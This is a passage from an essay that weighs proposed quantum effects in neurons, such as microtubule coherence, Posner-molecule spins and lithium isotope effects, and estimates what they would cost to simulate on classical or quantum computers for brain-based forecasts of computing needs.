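where *d* and *L* are the axon's diameter and length, *f* is the fraction of its surface that is bare, ε₀ is a constant of electricity, ΔU is the change in voltage, *q* is the charge of an ion and *h* is the thickness of the membrane. For an axon 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, this gives about a million ions. In the superposition, each of them would be both inside and outside the cell, in places about 10 nanometres apart.

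At body temperature, the water molecules and ions around the axon have quantum wavelengths of about 0.03 nanometres. This is so much shorter than the 10 nanometres between the two places that a single collision is enough to distinguish them and destroy the superposition. Each ion collides roughly once every 1e-14 seconds, and a collision with any of the million ions is enough, so the neuron loses coherence in about 1e-20 seconds. Even without collisions, electrical forces from nearby ions would destroy the superposition in 1e-19 seconds. Neural processes are far slower, taking 1e-3 to 1e-1 seconds.

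Changing the assumptions about the neuron cannot close a gap this large. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Tegmark suspected that people who thought brain tissue was isolated enough to sustain a superposition had confused losing coherence with losing energy. A grain drifting through water keeps moving through many collisions because each molecule takes only a little of its momentum, but the first collision destroys a superposition of the grain in two positions a centimetre apart.

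*Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, endorses the calculation. Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 essay in *Nature*. They pointed out that spikes and synaptic signals both involve thousands of ions or molecules, so neurons can send and receive only classical information.

Tegmark also argued that a quantum process hidden elsewhere in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. That would not prevent quantum computation, because a quantum computer also ends by giving a classical answer, when it no longer needs coherence. His calculation rules out quantum computing that uses the spikes themselves, but a molecule inside a neuron could still compute for a while and then affect a spike.

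### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is not computable, and needed a physical process that could explain this. In the 1990s he and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed one called orchestrated objective reduction. They located it in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that are 24 nanometres across and form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński describe the theory in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, and their account runs roughly as follows.

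1. Tubulin can take different shapes, and an electron in a pocket of the protein helps to determine which. Quantum effects on the electron can put the whole protein into a superposition of shapes.
2. Many tubulins join the same superposition and perform a quantum computation together.
3. Each shape puts the protein's mass in slightly different places, so each corresponds to a different curvature of spacetime. Penrose holds that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself after a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference.
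4. The result of the collapse influences the neuron, and is not computable.

By their estimates, a superposition of a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. If a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron took part, a superposition of that size would involve about 1,000 neurons.

The theory challenges brain-based forecasts in two ways. Quantum computation in microtubules would threaten only the efficient-simulation claim, because a Turing machine can compute whatever a standard quantum computer can. Only the collapse, which requires new physics, would threaten the computability claim.

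Tegmark calculated a coherence time for microtubules too. The model was an electrical disturbance, or kink, that travels along the tube carrying about 940 times the charge of an electron. For a kink in a superposition of two positions, the time is roughly

τ = 4π ε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s),

where *a* is the distance to the nearest ion outside, *m* is that ion's mass, *kT* is the thermal energy, *N* is the number of charges in the kink and *s* is the distance between the two positions. The result was 1e-13 seconds.

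Hagan and colleagues agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, but replied that Tegmark's kink was not part of their theory. For a superposition of tubulin shapes, they set *s* to the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's value. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative ends, and accounted for the surrounding material weakening electrical forces. These changes raised the estimated time the superposition would last to between 1e-5 and 1e-4 seconds. If ordered water and a gel of the protein actin kept ions ten times further away, the estimate would rise to between 1e-2 and 1e-1 seconds, which is long enough to affect a neuron.

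Most of the increase comes from the tiny value of *s*, which is hard to justify. An outside ion responds to how far the protein's charges move, and Hagan and colleagues describe a shape change that shifts the protein's mass by a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. That is about 0.2 nanometres, roughly 100,000 times the width of a nucleus. Using this distance in their formula reduces the time to around a nanosecond or less, before counting any increase from the gel.

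They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes coherence times shrink towards zero as the temperature falls, whereas real quantum systems stay coherent for longer in the cold. They are right that the formula fails near absolute zero, because it assumes that heat alone determines how precisely an ion's position is fixed, which is not reasonable at such temperatures. This does not show that the formula is wrong at 310 kelvin. Their comparison with lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because a power supply keeps pumping in energy, shows that warmth does not always prevent coherence, but not that a cell pumps energy into its microtubules in a way that would keep them coherent.

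A separate calculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gave a decoherence time of 1e-9 seconds for a microtubule disturbed by an ion and 1e-16 seconds for one disturbed by a dipole. The estimates in the table depend heavily on the assumptions.

| System in superposition | Assumption | Coherence time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and resting (Tegmark) | A million ions, 10 nanometres apart | 1e-20 to 1e-19 |
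| Kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | Positions at least 24 nanometres apart | 1e-13 |
| Microtubule (*Quantum Models of Mind*) | Disturbed by a dipole | 1e-16 |
| Microtubule (*Quantum Models of Mind*) | Disturbed by an ion | 1e-9 |
| Tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | Masses the width of a nucleus apart | 1e-5 to 1e-4 |
| Tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | The same, shielded by gel and ordered water | 1e-2 to 1e-1 |

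### Experiments on microtubules and on collapse

No experiment has yet shown a superposition of tubulin shapes lasting milliseconds. Several experiments have found other effects in microtubules that supporters of the theory regard as encouraging.

In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues studied how microtubules, which are made of the protein tubulin, respond to ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many tryptophan molecules share the absorbed energy coherently, they can emit light faster than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. The team calculated that networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubules should show superradiance. They also found that separate tubulin re-emitted about 11% of the light it absorbed, while assembled microtubules re-emitted about 18%.

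This experiment bears on duration but does little to support the theory. An excited tryptophan keeps its energy for only a few nanoseconds, and superradiance makes it emit that energy faster. Penrose and Hameroff also need a superposition of protein shapes, which is different from shared light energy. Gassab and colleagues add that nobody knows what would excite the tryptophans in a living brain, and that energy hopping classically between molecules might reproduce some of the results reported for microtubules. They consider microtubules "an interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate".

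*Magnetic Field-dependent Isotope Effect Supports Radical Pair Mechanism in Tubulin Polymerization* (Zadeh-Haghighi, Siguenza and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes a nucleus behave like a tiny magnet, affects how microtubules assemble. The researchers let tubulin assemble in test tubes with natural magnesium, which is mostly magnesium-24, or with nearly pure magnesium-25 or magnesium-26. Only magnesium-25 has nuclear spin. Half the samples were in a magnetic field of 3 millitesla, about 60 times as strong as the Earth's. More tubulin assembled when magnesium-25 and the field were both present (p < 1e-7). The field made no significant difference with natural magnesium or magnesium-26.

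The choice of isotopes strengthens the design because magnesium-25 lies between the others in mass, so an effect of mass alone should not single it out. Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues explain the result with radical pairs, pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of the two electrons can point in the same or opposite directions. Magnetic fields and nearby nuclei shift the balance between these states, and the reaction proceeds at a different rate in each.

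Their model fits the data well, but it has seven adjustable parameters for only six combinations of isotope and field, and it does not identify the radicals. A better test will be whether assembly with magnesium-25 falls again in fields above 5 millitesla, and also falls when the Earth's field is almost absent, as the model predicts. Gassab and colleagues say the finding needs independent replication; Travis Craddock is an author of both papers. The experiment is relevant to duration, since the spins in the model stay coherent for 0.1 to 10 microseconds, but not yet to influence, because the test tubes contained no neurons.

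Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them, and then had them breathe 4% isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns a rat upright, a large effect (Cohen's *d* of 1.9). This is evidence that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works. But the study did not measure quantum coherence, and the drug could have acted through ordinary cell biology, because microtubules also carry cargo along axons and help to maintain a neuron's structure.

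Physicists have also tested the collapse by which a superposition in a microtubule is supposed to affect the neuron. In a version of the idea developed by Lajos Diósi, gravitational collapse shakes charged particles slightly and makes them emit faint radiation. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. They found so little that they ruled out the simplest version of the model, which has no adjustable parameter. Penrose's own proposal does not specify how the collapse unfolds and need not produce radiation, so this result does not rule it out, but the proposal is also harder to test for the same reason.

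### Nuclear spins in Posner molecules

In *Quantum Cognition*, the physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) looked for a part of the cell that could stay coherent for long enough. He chose the spins of atomic nuclei because their surroundings affect them so weakly. Tegmark's calculation does not apply to these spins, since it concerns charged particles in two places at once. Electric fields disturb nuclei with a spin greater than one half. Among the common elements of biochemistry, only hydrogen and phosphorus have a nuclear spin of exactly one half, and Fisher settled on phosphorus.

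A phosphorus nucleus in a phosphate ion dissolved in water keeps its coherence for about a second. Fisher proposed that it lasts much longer in a Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates about a nanometre wide. The magnetism of nearby water would turn the phosphorus spins about 1e3 times a second. But the molecule tumbles about 1e11 times a second, so these disturbances mostly average out, and the coherence time becomes

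1e11 ÷ (1e3)² = 1e5 seconds,

or about a day. The rest of the proposal connects these spins to neurons.

1. An enzyme splits a larger ion, pyrophosphate, into two phosphates whose nuclear spins are entangled.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium outside the cell to form Posner molecules. If two molecules each receive one phosphate from the same pair, they become entangled.
3. After releasing its chemical signal, a neuron pulls pieces of membrane back in to form small sacs, which may capture Posner molecules. The molecules dissolve in the acid inside the sacs, a transport protein moves their phosphates into the cell, and new Posner molecules form there.
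4. Two Posner molecules that meet can bind only if their combined spin state has the right symmetry. The binding therefore acts as a measurement of the spins.
5. The bound pair dissolves easily and releases 18 calcium ions, which can trigger the release of more transmitter and make the next neuron more likely to fire.

If entangled molecules ended up in different neurons, those neurons' firing would be correlated in a way no classical signal could produce. Fisher called this "an intricate story, with multiple links in the chain" and suggested experiments that could refute it.

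Later work has weakened several of the links. *Posner qubits* (2018) derived an upper limit of 37 minutes on the entanglement's lifetime and argued that the real time was probably much shorter. *The Dynamical Ensemble of the Posner Molecule is not Symmetric* (2021) disputed that the molecule has the symmetry the binding rule requires. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) simulated a Posner molecule among about 4,000 water molecules, then followed the spins of entangled nuclei in two such molecules. The entanglement decayed in less than a second. It lasted for hundreds of seconds in a smaller cluster of calcium and phosphate, so long-lasting entanglement may still be possible. But Fisher's binding rule depends on the threefold symmetry of the larger molecule, so the smaller one would need some other way to affect calcium.

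The entangling step is also in doubt. Gassab and colleagues cite realistic models in which splitting pyrophosphate is an inefficient way to create and keep entanglement. They also note that nobody has established that suitable Posner molecules form and persist in the body. *Posner molecules* (2017) reports that two of the molecules bind strongly, with an energy of roughly 5 electronvolts, but this calculation was for a vacuum.

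Fisher estimates that free phosphates stay coherent for only about a second, so in step 3 the old molecules have to dissolve and the new ones form within that time.

### Lithium isotopes

Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and Fisher's proposal implies that its two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, should affect behaviour differently if the drug works through nuclear spins. Two lithium ions could replace the calcium ion at the centre of a Posner molecule, and their nuclear spins would then disturb the phosphorus spins. The two isotopes have different nuclear spins. In water, the spin of lithium-6 stays coherent for up to five minutes and that of lithium-7 for about ten seconds.

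Some experiments on rats have found such a difference. In a 1986 study that Fisher cites, Jeri Sechzer and colleagues reported that mother rats fed lithium-6 were unusually alert and those fed lithium-7 unusually sluggish. Aaron Ettenberg and colleagues later gave lithium-6 to 16 rats and lithium-7 to another 16, then made them hyperactive with ketamine. According to *Entangled radicals may explain lithium effects on hyperactivity*, the rats on lithium-6 travelled 20,112 centimetres in an hour and those on lithium-7 25,630, about 27% further.

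Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, compared these results with studies of possible mechanisms. Lithium's two best-known enzyme targets respond equally to both isotopes, and so does a sodium channel that lets lithium into neurons. The one promising difference is in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and store calcium. In mitochondria from mouse brains, lithium-7 changed the calcium storage capacity more than lithium-6 did. The isotopes also affect how calcium phosphate clumps in a test tube, which would fit a mechanism involving Posner molecules.

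Bukhteeva, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of lithium isotopes on sodium/lithium co-transport and calcium efflux*, tested whether lithium-6 and lithium-7 differ in how they affect calcium release from mitochondria. They used mouse heart mitochondria and a dye that glows when it binds calcium, and found that the mitochondria released calcium at the same rate with either isotope. However, the mitochondria took up more lithium-6 than lithium-7. Delacour and colleagues describe an experiment on brain and liver mitochondria that showed no such preference.

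Differences in uptake could explain the behaviour more simply. One older study found that the rat cortex accumulates about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. Rats given lithium-6 may therefore have had more lithium in their brains, even though Ettenberg's groups had similar levels in their blood.

The isotopes differ in mass as well as spin, and lithium, unlike magnesium, has no third stable isotope that could separate the two effects. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* proposes nuclear spin as the cause mainly by elimination, on the grounds that mass seems unimportant to where lithium goes in the body. Even if spin is responsible, it could be acting through radical pairs rather than Posner molecules.

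The most direct test of influence on signalling is a study that Bukhteeva and colleagues cite, in which lithium's two isotopes had large and opposite effects on electrical responses in rat hippocampal tissue. Delacour and colleagues still consider the link from mitochondria to signalling in living neurons missing, and they describe whether the isotope effects are real and useful as "to be determined". A confirmed effect would show that added lithium can disturb neurons through its nuclear spin, but not that the undisturbed brain computes with nuclear spins.

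### Quantum effects that only change a rate

The best-established quantum effects in living cells are modest. One is tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Enzymes in all kinds of cells speed up reactions by moving hydrogen from one molecule to another, and in some of these reactions part of the hydrogen tunnels. Biochemists detect this by replacing hydrogen with its heavier isotope deuterium, which tunnels less easily. In some reactions, the resulting change in speed and how it varies with temperature do not fit a model in which every atom climbs the barrier.

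Tunnelling meets the conditions of influence and usefulness, since neurons could not work without enzymes. But it fails the condition that there be no substitute, because a program can use a measured reaction rate without representing the tunnelling. If tunnelling raised the rate of a reaction from 100 to 150 per second, a simulation would store 150 instead of 100 and perform the same number of operations.

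Radical pairs are nearly as easy to simulate. The spins in the magnesium model have 96 basic states, few enough for an ordinary laptop to handle. A modeller could calculate the reaction rate once for each strength of magnetic field and put the results in a short table for the neuron simulation to use.

Ion channels are a more speculative case. Some physicists have suggested that ions cross the narrowest part of a channel as a coherent wave spread over several positions, which might help the channel select one kind of ion. Gassab and colleagues report that classical models with random jumps reproduce many of the measured currents, and that few observations would require coherence. Even if these physicists were right, a neuron model that used the channel's measured current would already include the effect.

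### Whether quantum computation would help a brain

Finding quantum coherence in neurons would not show that it was useful. Quantum computers have large known advantages on certain problems, such as simulating quantum systems and factoring large numbers, but people are very bad at factoring. Nobody has shown that recognising faces, using language or planning a journey benefits from quantum methods in the same way. In a 2006 paper, Abninder Litt and colleagues argued that no psychological finding, including those about mathematical thinking, needs a quantum explanation. They also argued that quantum effects happen on the wrong timescale for neural processing.

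Penrose would reply that mathematical understanding is such a finding, but his reply depends on the Gödel argument. The mathematics that AI programs produced in 2026 counts against the broader version of that argument. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) makes a more concrete case by working out which information-processing tasks Posner molecules could perform in principle, but it sometimes assumes complete control over the atoms and molecules. Engineers need elaborate equipment to approach that control, and nobody has found anything in a cell that provides it.

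AI programs that prove theorems already do that kind of work on classical computers. A critic could still argue that other tasks have no classical shortcut, but would need to say which tasks.

The table compares the proposals on the present evidence.

| Proposal | Duration | Influence | Usefulness | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpositions of firing and resting | Fails by at least ten orders of magnitude | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
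| Orchestrated objective reduction | Disputed; no measurement of the required coherence | No direct evidence | Rests on the Gödel argument | No evidence |
| Posner molecules | Possible in simulations of smaller clusters | Suggestive lithium studies, several missing links | Shown only in theory | No evidence |
| Radical pairs | Long enough to change a reaction | Possible; the tubulin result needs replication | Unknown | Fails, because a table of rates is enough |
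| Tunnelling in enzymes | Long-lived coherence not needed | Established | Established | Fails, because a measured rate is enough |

### Quantum theories of consciousness

Much of the interest in these proposals comes from people who want to explain conscious experience, and orchestrated objective reduction is primarily a theory of consciousness. A quantum basis for experience would not by itself change how much computation any task requires. If collapses in microtubules produced experience without changing any spikes, a digital program that reproduced the spikes would perform the same tasks as the brain, possibly without experiencing anything.

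Chandaria and colleagues treat consciousness and intelligence as separable in principle, but note that many of the features used to identify consciousness in theories of it overlap with those that general intelligence requires. If experience turned out to be necessary for some ability, and a quantum process necessary for experience, the process would matter to a forecast. It would then influence spikes and be useful for performing tasks, and experiments could look for both effects. The anaesthesia study in rats does not do this, because the time a rat takes to lose a reflex does not show what its microtubules contribute to the tasks it performs while awake.

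## The cost of simulating a quantum brain

If neurons sustain coherence and use it to perform tasks, a classical program that reproduced what they did might need no extra computation, or it might need more than the observable universe could perform. The amount depends mostly on how many molecules share one coherent state and how strongly entangled they are.

### Why each qubit doubles the cost

A qubit is a quantum unit with two basic states, such as a nuclear spin that can point up or down. Describing *n* classical two-state units takes *n* bits. But *n* qubits can be in a superposition of all 2<sup>n</sup> strings of *n* 0s and 1s. Each string has a number, called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of finding the qubits in that arrangement. Storing a general state therefore takes 2<sup>n</sup> amplitudes. For 50 qubits that is about 1e15 numbers, which would fill nine million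 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and for 100 qubits it is about 1e30 numbers.

A program can often handle ordinary probabilities by following a random sample of the possibilities. This works badly for amplitudes. They can be negative as well as positive, so two routes to the same string can cancel each other, and a program that follows only one of them will get the wrong answer.

The most direct simulation method stores every amplitude and updates them all at each operation, or *gate*. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, give its running time as roughly 2<sup>n</sup> × *G*, where *n* is the number of qubits and *G* is the number of gates. Adding one qubit therefore increases the running time as much as doubling the number of gates.

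### States that take fewer numbers

Many quantum states need far less memory than this. Two qubits have four amplitudes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the qubits are not entangled, each has its own two amplitudes, and multiplying one qubit's amplitudes by the other's gives all four, so *ad* = *bc*. The program can store unentangled qubits separately, using only 2*n* numbers for *n* qubits. In a fully entangled pair, *a* and *d* might both be 0.71 while *b* and *c* are 0. Then *ad* is about 0.5 and *bc* is 0, so the program cannot describe each qubit separately.

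A state with limited entanglement takes an intermediate amount of memory to simulate. Take 100 qubits in a line, and suppose that wherever one cuts the line, the state is a sum of at most *k* terms, each describing the two sides separately. A program can store this state as a chain of small tables with about 2*k*<sup>2</sup> numbers per qubit. If *k* is 100, the state takes about two million numbers. With strong entanglement, *k* can reach 2<sup>50</sup>, and the method saves no memory.

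Some gates are also easier to simulate than others. Meichanetzidis and colleagues mention a method for circuits built mostly from Clifford gates, a standard set that can entangle any number of qubits. The computation it needs grows exponentially only with the number of non-Clifford gates. If the program has to predict only the average result for one qubit, it can also ignore every qubit that could not have influenced that one. After three rounds in which each qubit interacts with one partner per round, at most eight qubits can affect the result, however many the circuit has.

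Noise usually makes a quantum system easier to simulate because it destroys entanglement. If each qubit tends to lose coherence after interacting with one or two others, the entangled groups stay small and a program can simulate them separately. The exception is when the noise is weak enough for a quantum computer to correct its own errors. A brain that performed a large quantum computation would need either very little noise or some natural form of error correction.

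The number of coherent molecules can therefore be a poor guide to how much computation a simulation needs. In the superradiance that Babcock and colleagues studied, 100,000 tryptophan molecules might share the energy of a single absorbed photon. Only one of them can hold the energy at a time, so the state has 100,000 amplitudes, one per molecule, rather than 2<sup>100,000</sup>.

### Four kinds of quantum brain

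The table separates four things that quantum effects might do in neurons.

| Quantum effects in the brain | Extra cost on a classical computer | Would a quantum computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rate of a reaction | None, since the program stores the rate | No need |
| Occur in small, isolated clusters | Doubles with each qubit in a cluster | Only if the clusters are large |
| Entangle molecules across many neurons | Possibly more than any computer could supply | Yes |
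| Collapse with results no Turing machine can compute | No amount of computation is enough | No |

Enzyme tunnelling and radical pairs only set the rates of chemical reactions, so if they are the brain's only quantum effects, no estimate of brain FLOP/s needs to change.

### One small cluster in each neuron

Suppose that each of 1e11 neurons contains one cluster of *n* qubits, isolated from all the others. A program updates each cluster 1,000 times a second and spends one FLOP on each stored number, so the whole brain needs

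FLOP/s = 1e11 × 1,000 × 2<sup>n</sup>.

| Qubits per cluster | Numbers per cluster | FLOP/s for the brain | Memory for all clusters (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1e3 | 1e17 | 8e14 |
| 20 | 1e6 | 1e20 | 8e17 |
| 30 | 1e9 | 1e23 | 9e20 |

With clusters of 10 qubits, the total would be at the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. It would pass 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough, once the clusters reached 24 qubits. A Posner molecule has six phosphorus spins, so two entangled molecules would form a cluster of 12 qubits, and clusters of that size would bring the total to about 4e17 FLOP/s.

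One FLOP per amplitude per update is optimistic. A two-qubit gate replaces each amplitude with a weighted sum of four, which takes about 30 FLOP, and a cluster might need 20 such gates between updates. That would multiply every total by 600, about the same as adding nine qubits to each cluster. The number of clusters matters much less than their size. If each of 1e14 synapses had its own 10-qubit cluster, the total would be 1e20 FLOP/s, the same as with one 20-qubit cluster per neuron.

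A program could also avoid most of this work if the clusters were all alike. Suppose each 10-qubit cluster starts every millisecond in the same state, receives one of 1,000 possible signals and produces one of 1,000 possible results. One table of a million probabilities then covers every neuron. Picking a result from the table takes about ten comparisons, so simulating all the brain's clusters takes about 1e15 operations per second. The shortcut fails for 30-qubit clusters if the number of possible signals and the number of possible results each equal the number of basic states, because the table would have 1e18 entries. It also fails if the clusters stay coherent from one millisecond to the next, because each cluster's state then depends on its own history.

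Real clusters might not be perfectly isolated. *Structural Conditions for Distributed Quantum Advantage* (2026) proves that circuits which are easy to simulate stay easy when only a few gates join them. The method replaces each joining gate with a sum of separate operations on the two sides (six in one example) and adds up the results. With six per gate, two 20-qubit clusters joined by three gates would take 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 combinations of about two million amplitudes each, or 4.5e8 amplitudes in all. Simulating them as one 40-qubit cluster would take 1e12. Each extra joining gate multiplies the work by six, so with eight the method is slower than simulating the two clusters as one.

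### Counting tubulins

People who think that microtubules compute have published their own estimates of the brain's capacity. *Modelling Microtubules in the Brain as n-qudit Quantum Hopfield Network and Beyond* (2015) reports a 2011 estimate by Penrose and Hameroff, who assumed 1e8 tubulins per neuron, each switching 1e7 times a second. This gives 1e15 operations per second for one neuron, which equals Carlsmith's preferred figure for the whole brain, and 1e26 for the brain. *Theory of Brain Function, Quantum Mechanics and Superstrings* assumes 1e7 tubulins per neuron, each switching 1e10 times a second, and arrives at 1e28 for the brain. It adds that inefficiency and uninvolved tubulins might reduce this to 1e25.

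These estimates, like Kurzweil's, multiply the number of parts by their speed. The calculation would be the same if tubulins were classical switches, so it does not measure the computing power needed to simulate a quantum computation. If tubulins were classical, 1e26 FLOP/s would probably be far too high, because it counts every change of shape as a useful operation. Carlsmith showed with a graphics chip that counting switches this way can overestimate a machine's capacity by a factor of 200,000. But 1e26 would be far too low if the tubulins in one neuron formed a general entangled state, which would have 2<sup>100,000,000</sup> amplitudes, a number with about 30 million digits.

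Orchestrated objective reduction needs an even larger number of coherent tubulins, about a billion. *Emergent Consciousness* puts them all in one cell, but a neuron contains fewer than that on either of the counts just given. If they are spread over many neurons, as Hagan and colleagues suggest, the computation needed to simulate them also depends on how the neurons are entangled.

### Coherence across many neurons

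Entanglement between neurons could make classical simulation infeasible even if each neuron contributed only one qubit. A general state of 100 neurons would have 1e30 amplitudes, and updating them 1,000 times a second would take 1e33 FLOP/s. At about 405 neurons, the number of amplitudes would reach 1e122, the cosmological limit on bits that Aaronson cites. Some methods use much less memory by recalculating amplitudes as needed, but they still take exponential time. No known fast classical method works for every such state, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

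Only the efficient-simulation claim would then fail; Deutsch's principle would still hold. A quantum computer could represent each coherent unit in the brain with one or a few qubits, so the computing resources needed would no longer grow exponentially with the number of units. Unless some classical program could do the brain's tasks another way, a forecaster would have to predict when quantum computers will be large and cheap enough.

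That would be hard to do with 2026 hardware. At the end of November, Aaronson (2026) still treated a scalable quantum computer that could run Shor's factoring algorithm as hypothetical in *Now It Can Be Told*. Researchers have used existing quantum computers to sample the outputs of random circuits, which a classical computer could not do in a reasonable time, but Meichanetzidis and colleagues note that this sampling solves no particular problem. They also say that quantum computers perform each operation much more slowly than classical ones.

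Craig Gidney's 2025 design for factoring a 2,048-bit number needs fewer than a million noisy qubits. Simulating a billion entangled tubulins would take at least a billion reliable qubits, each made from many noisy ones through error correction. Moravec and Kurzweil could extrapolate from decades of computer chip prices, but nobody has comparable data for quantum computers of this kind.

If collapse is non-computable, as Penrose believes, and the brain depends on it to perform its tasks, quantum computers would not help either. Engineers would have to build a device in which the same collapse occurs, and the forecast would depend on a technology that nobody has designed.

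### Whether people show a quantum speed-up

If large quantum computations helped people with their tasks, we might expect people to do something that is very hard for classical computers. But nobody factors large numbers by intuition, and chemists cannot work out a molecule's energy levels by picturing it.

This is only weak evidence, because a brain might contain a quantum process that serves only one purpose. The retina does a great deal of computation, but nobody can use it for arithmetic. A special-purpose quantum process would still have to help with some task, and the known quantum speed-ups are for problems unlike everyday ones. Most of the dramatic speed-ups depend on an exact hidden pattern in the input, such as the repeating sequence that Shor's algorithm finds. In November 2026 an AI at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems, on which cryptographers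 had based codes meant to resist quantum computers. Its running time grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, and Aaronson describes it as impractical even on a scalable quantum computer. Like factoring, structured lattice problems have an exact mathematical structure that faces and conversations do not obviously have.

Quantum computers also have a smaller advantage that applies more widely. Grover's algorithm can search *N* unsorted items in about √*N* steps. Meichanetzidis and colleagues report that researchers generally regard such quadratic speed-ups as impractical, because quantum operations are slow and classical programs for these problems are very good. The same would apply to a brain. If neurons took a millisecond per step and a chip took a nanosecond, the brain would be faster only when searching more than 1e12 items. Such a search would take the brain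 at least 17 minutes or so, so the speed-up could not explain anything people do in a second.

### Random inputs and the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

A theorem from 2026 rules out one kind of advantage that a quantum brain might have had. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI research system had proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture is about computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s, where a computer's work is the number of times it looks at the string. A classical computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread one look over many positions.

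PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how a classical computer can imitate the quantum one. After *T* looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits of the string. The theorem guarantees that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit substantially influences its value. The classical computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the remaining bits hardly affect the result. For all but a small fraction of strings, the number of looks this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*.

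A critic therefore cannot argue that neurons use coherence to reach yes-or-no decisions about random input with exponentially fewer readings than a classical computer would need. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that the theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm and that quantum computers can still have an exponential advantage on random inputs when the task is to find something rather than answer yes or no. The theorem also does not strictly apply to perception, because what people see and hear is far from random.

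It also doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a quantum brain. Aaronson points out that simulating quantum physics and chemistry generally doesn't involve looking up bits in a string. A program that simulated entangled neurons would be simulating quantum physics.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some constant above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations in October 2026. In the form given by Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, 3-SAT with *n* variables and a proportional number of conditions takes at most about

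2<sup>O(n/√log n)</sup>

steps, where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, it implied that no method for finding *k* points in a network that are all linked to one another could do much better than checking every group of *k*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that such conclusions have lost their support but may still be true. It adds that the new algorithm gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

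This matters for quantum brains because a program can turn the simulation of a quantum circuit into a question about 3-SAT. It writes a formula in which the different ways of satisfying the conditions correspond to different routes through the circuit, then counts them to obtain an amplitude. The new algorithms can count solutions as well as find them, so they do speed up some quantum simulations. But the formula needs variables for every gate as well as every qubit. Meichanetzidis and colleagues calculate that the new method beats storing all the amplitudes only if the number of gates grows more slowly than

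n × √log n.

For a billion qubits, ignoring constant factors, this allows about five gates per qubit. If tubulins switched 10 million times a second and stayed coherent for half a second, each would switch five million times, far more than this allows. Shor's algorithm and most simulations of molecules also need too many gates to benefit.

Even the circuits that qualify would remain impractical to simulate. Meichanetzidis and colleagues cite an estimate that, on a standard class of hard 3-SAT problems, the new algorithms become faster than the simplest brute-force search only when the number of variables has more than 160 billion digits.

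A fast way to decide whether a formula has any solution would probably not be enough either. An amplitude is the difference between large counts that nearly cancel. If two counts are both close to a trillion and differ by a million, estimates accurate to within 1% could each be off by about ten billion, which is far too much to recover the difference. A fast decision method would give counts with roughly this kind of error, so quantum systems might remain hard to simulate even if P equals NP. A proof that P equals NP also looks unlikely. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%.

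It went back up because Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications for the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Permanents also give the amplitudes for identical photons passing through a network of mirrors, so the proof rules out one kind of shortcut for calculating those amplitudes exactly. A simulation may need only approximate amplitudes, however.

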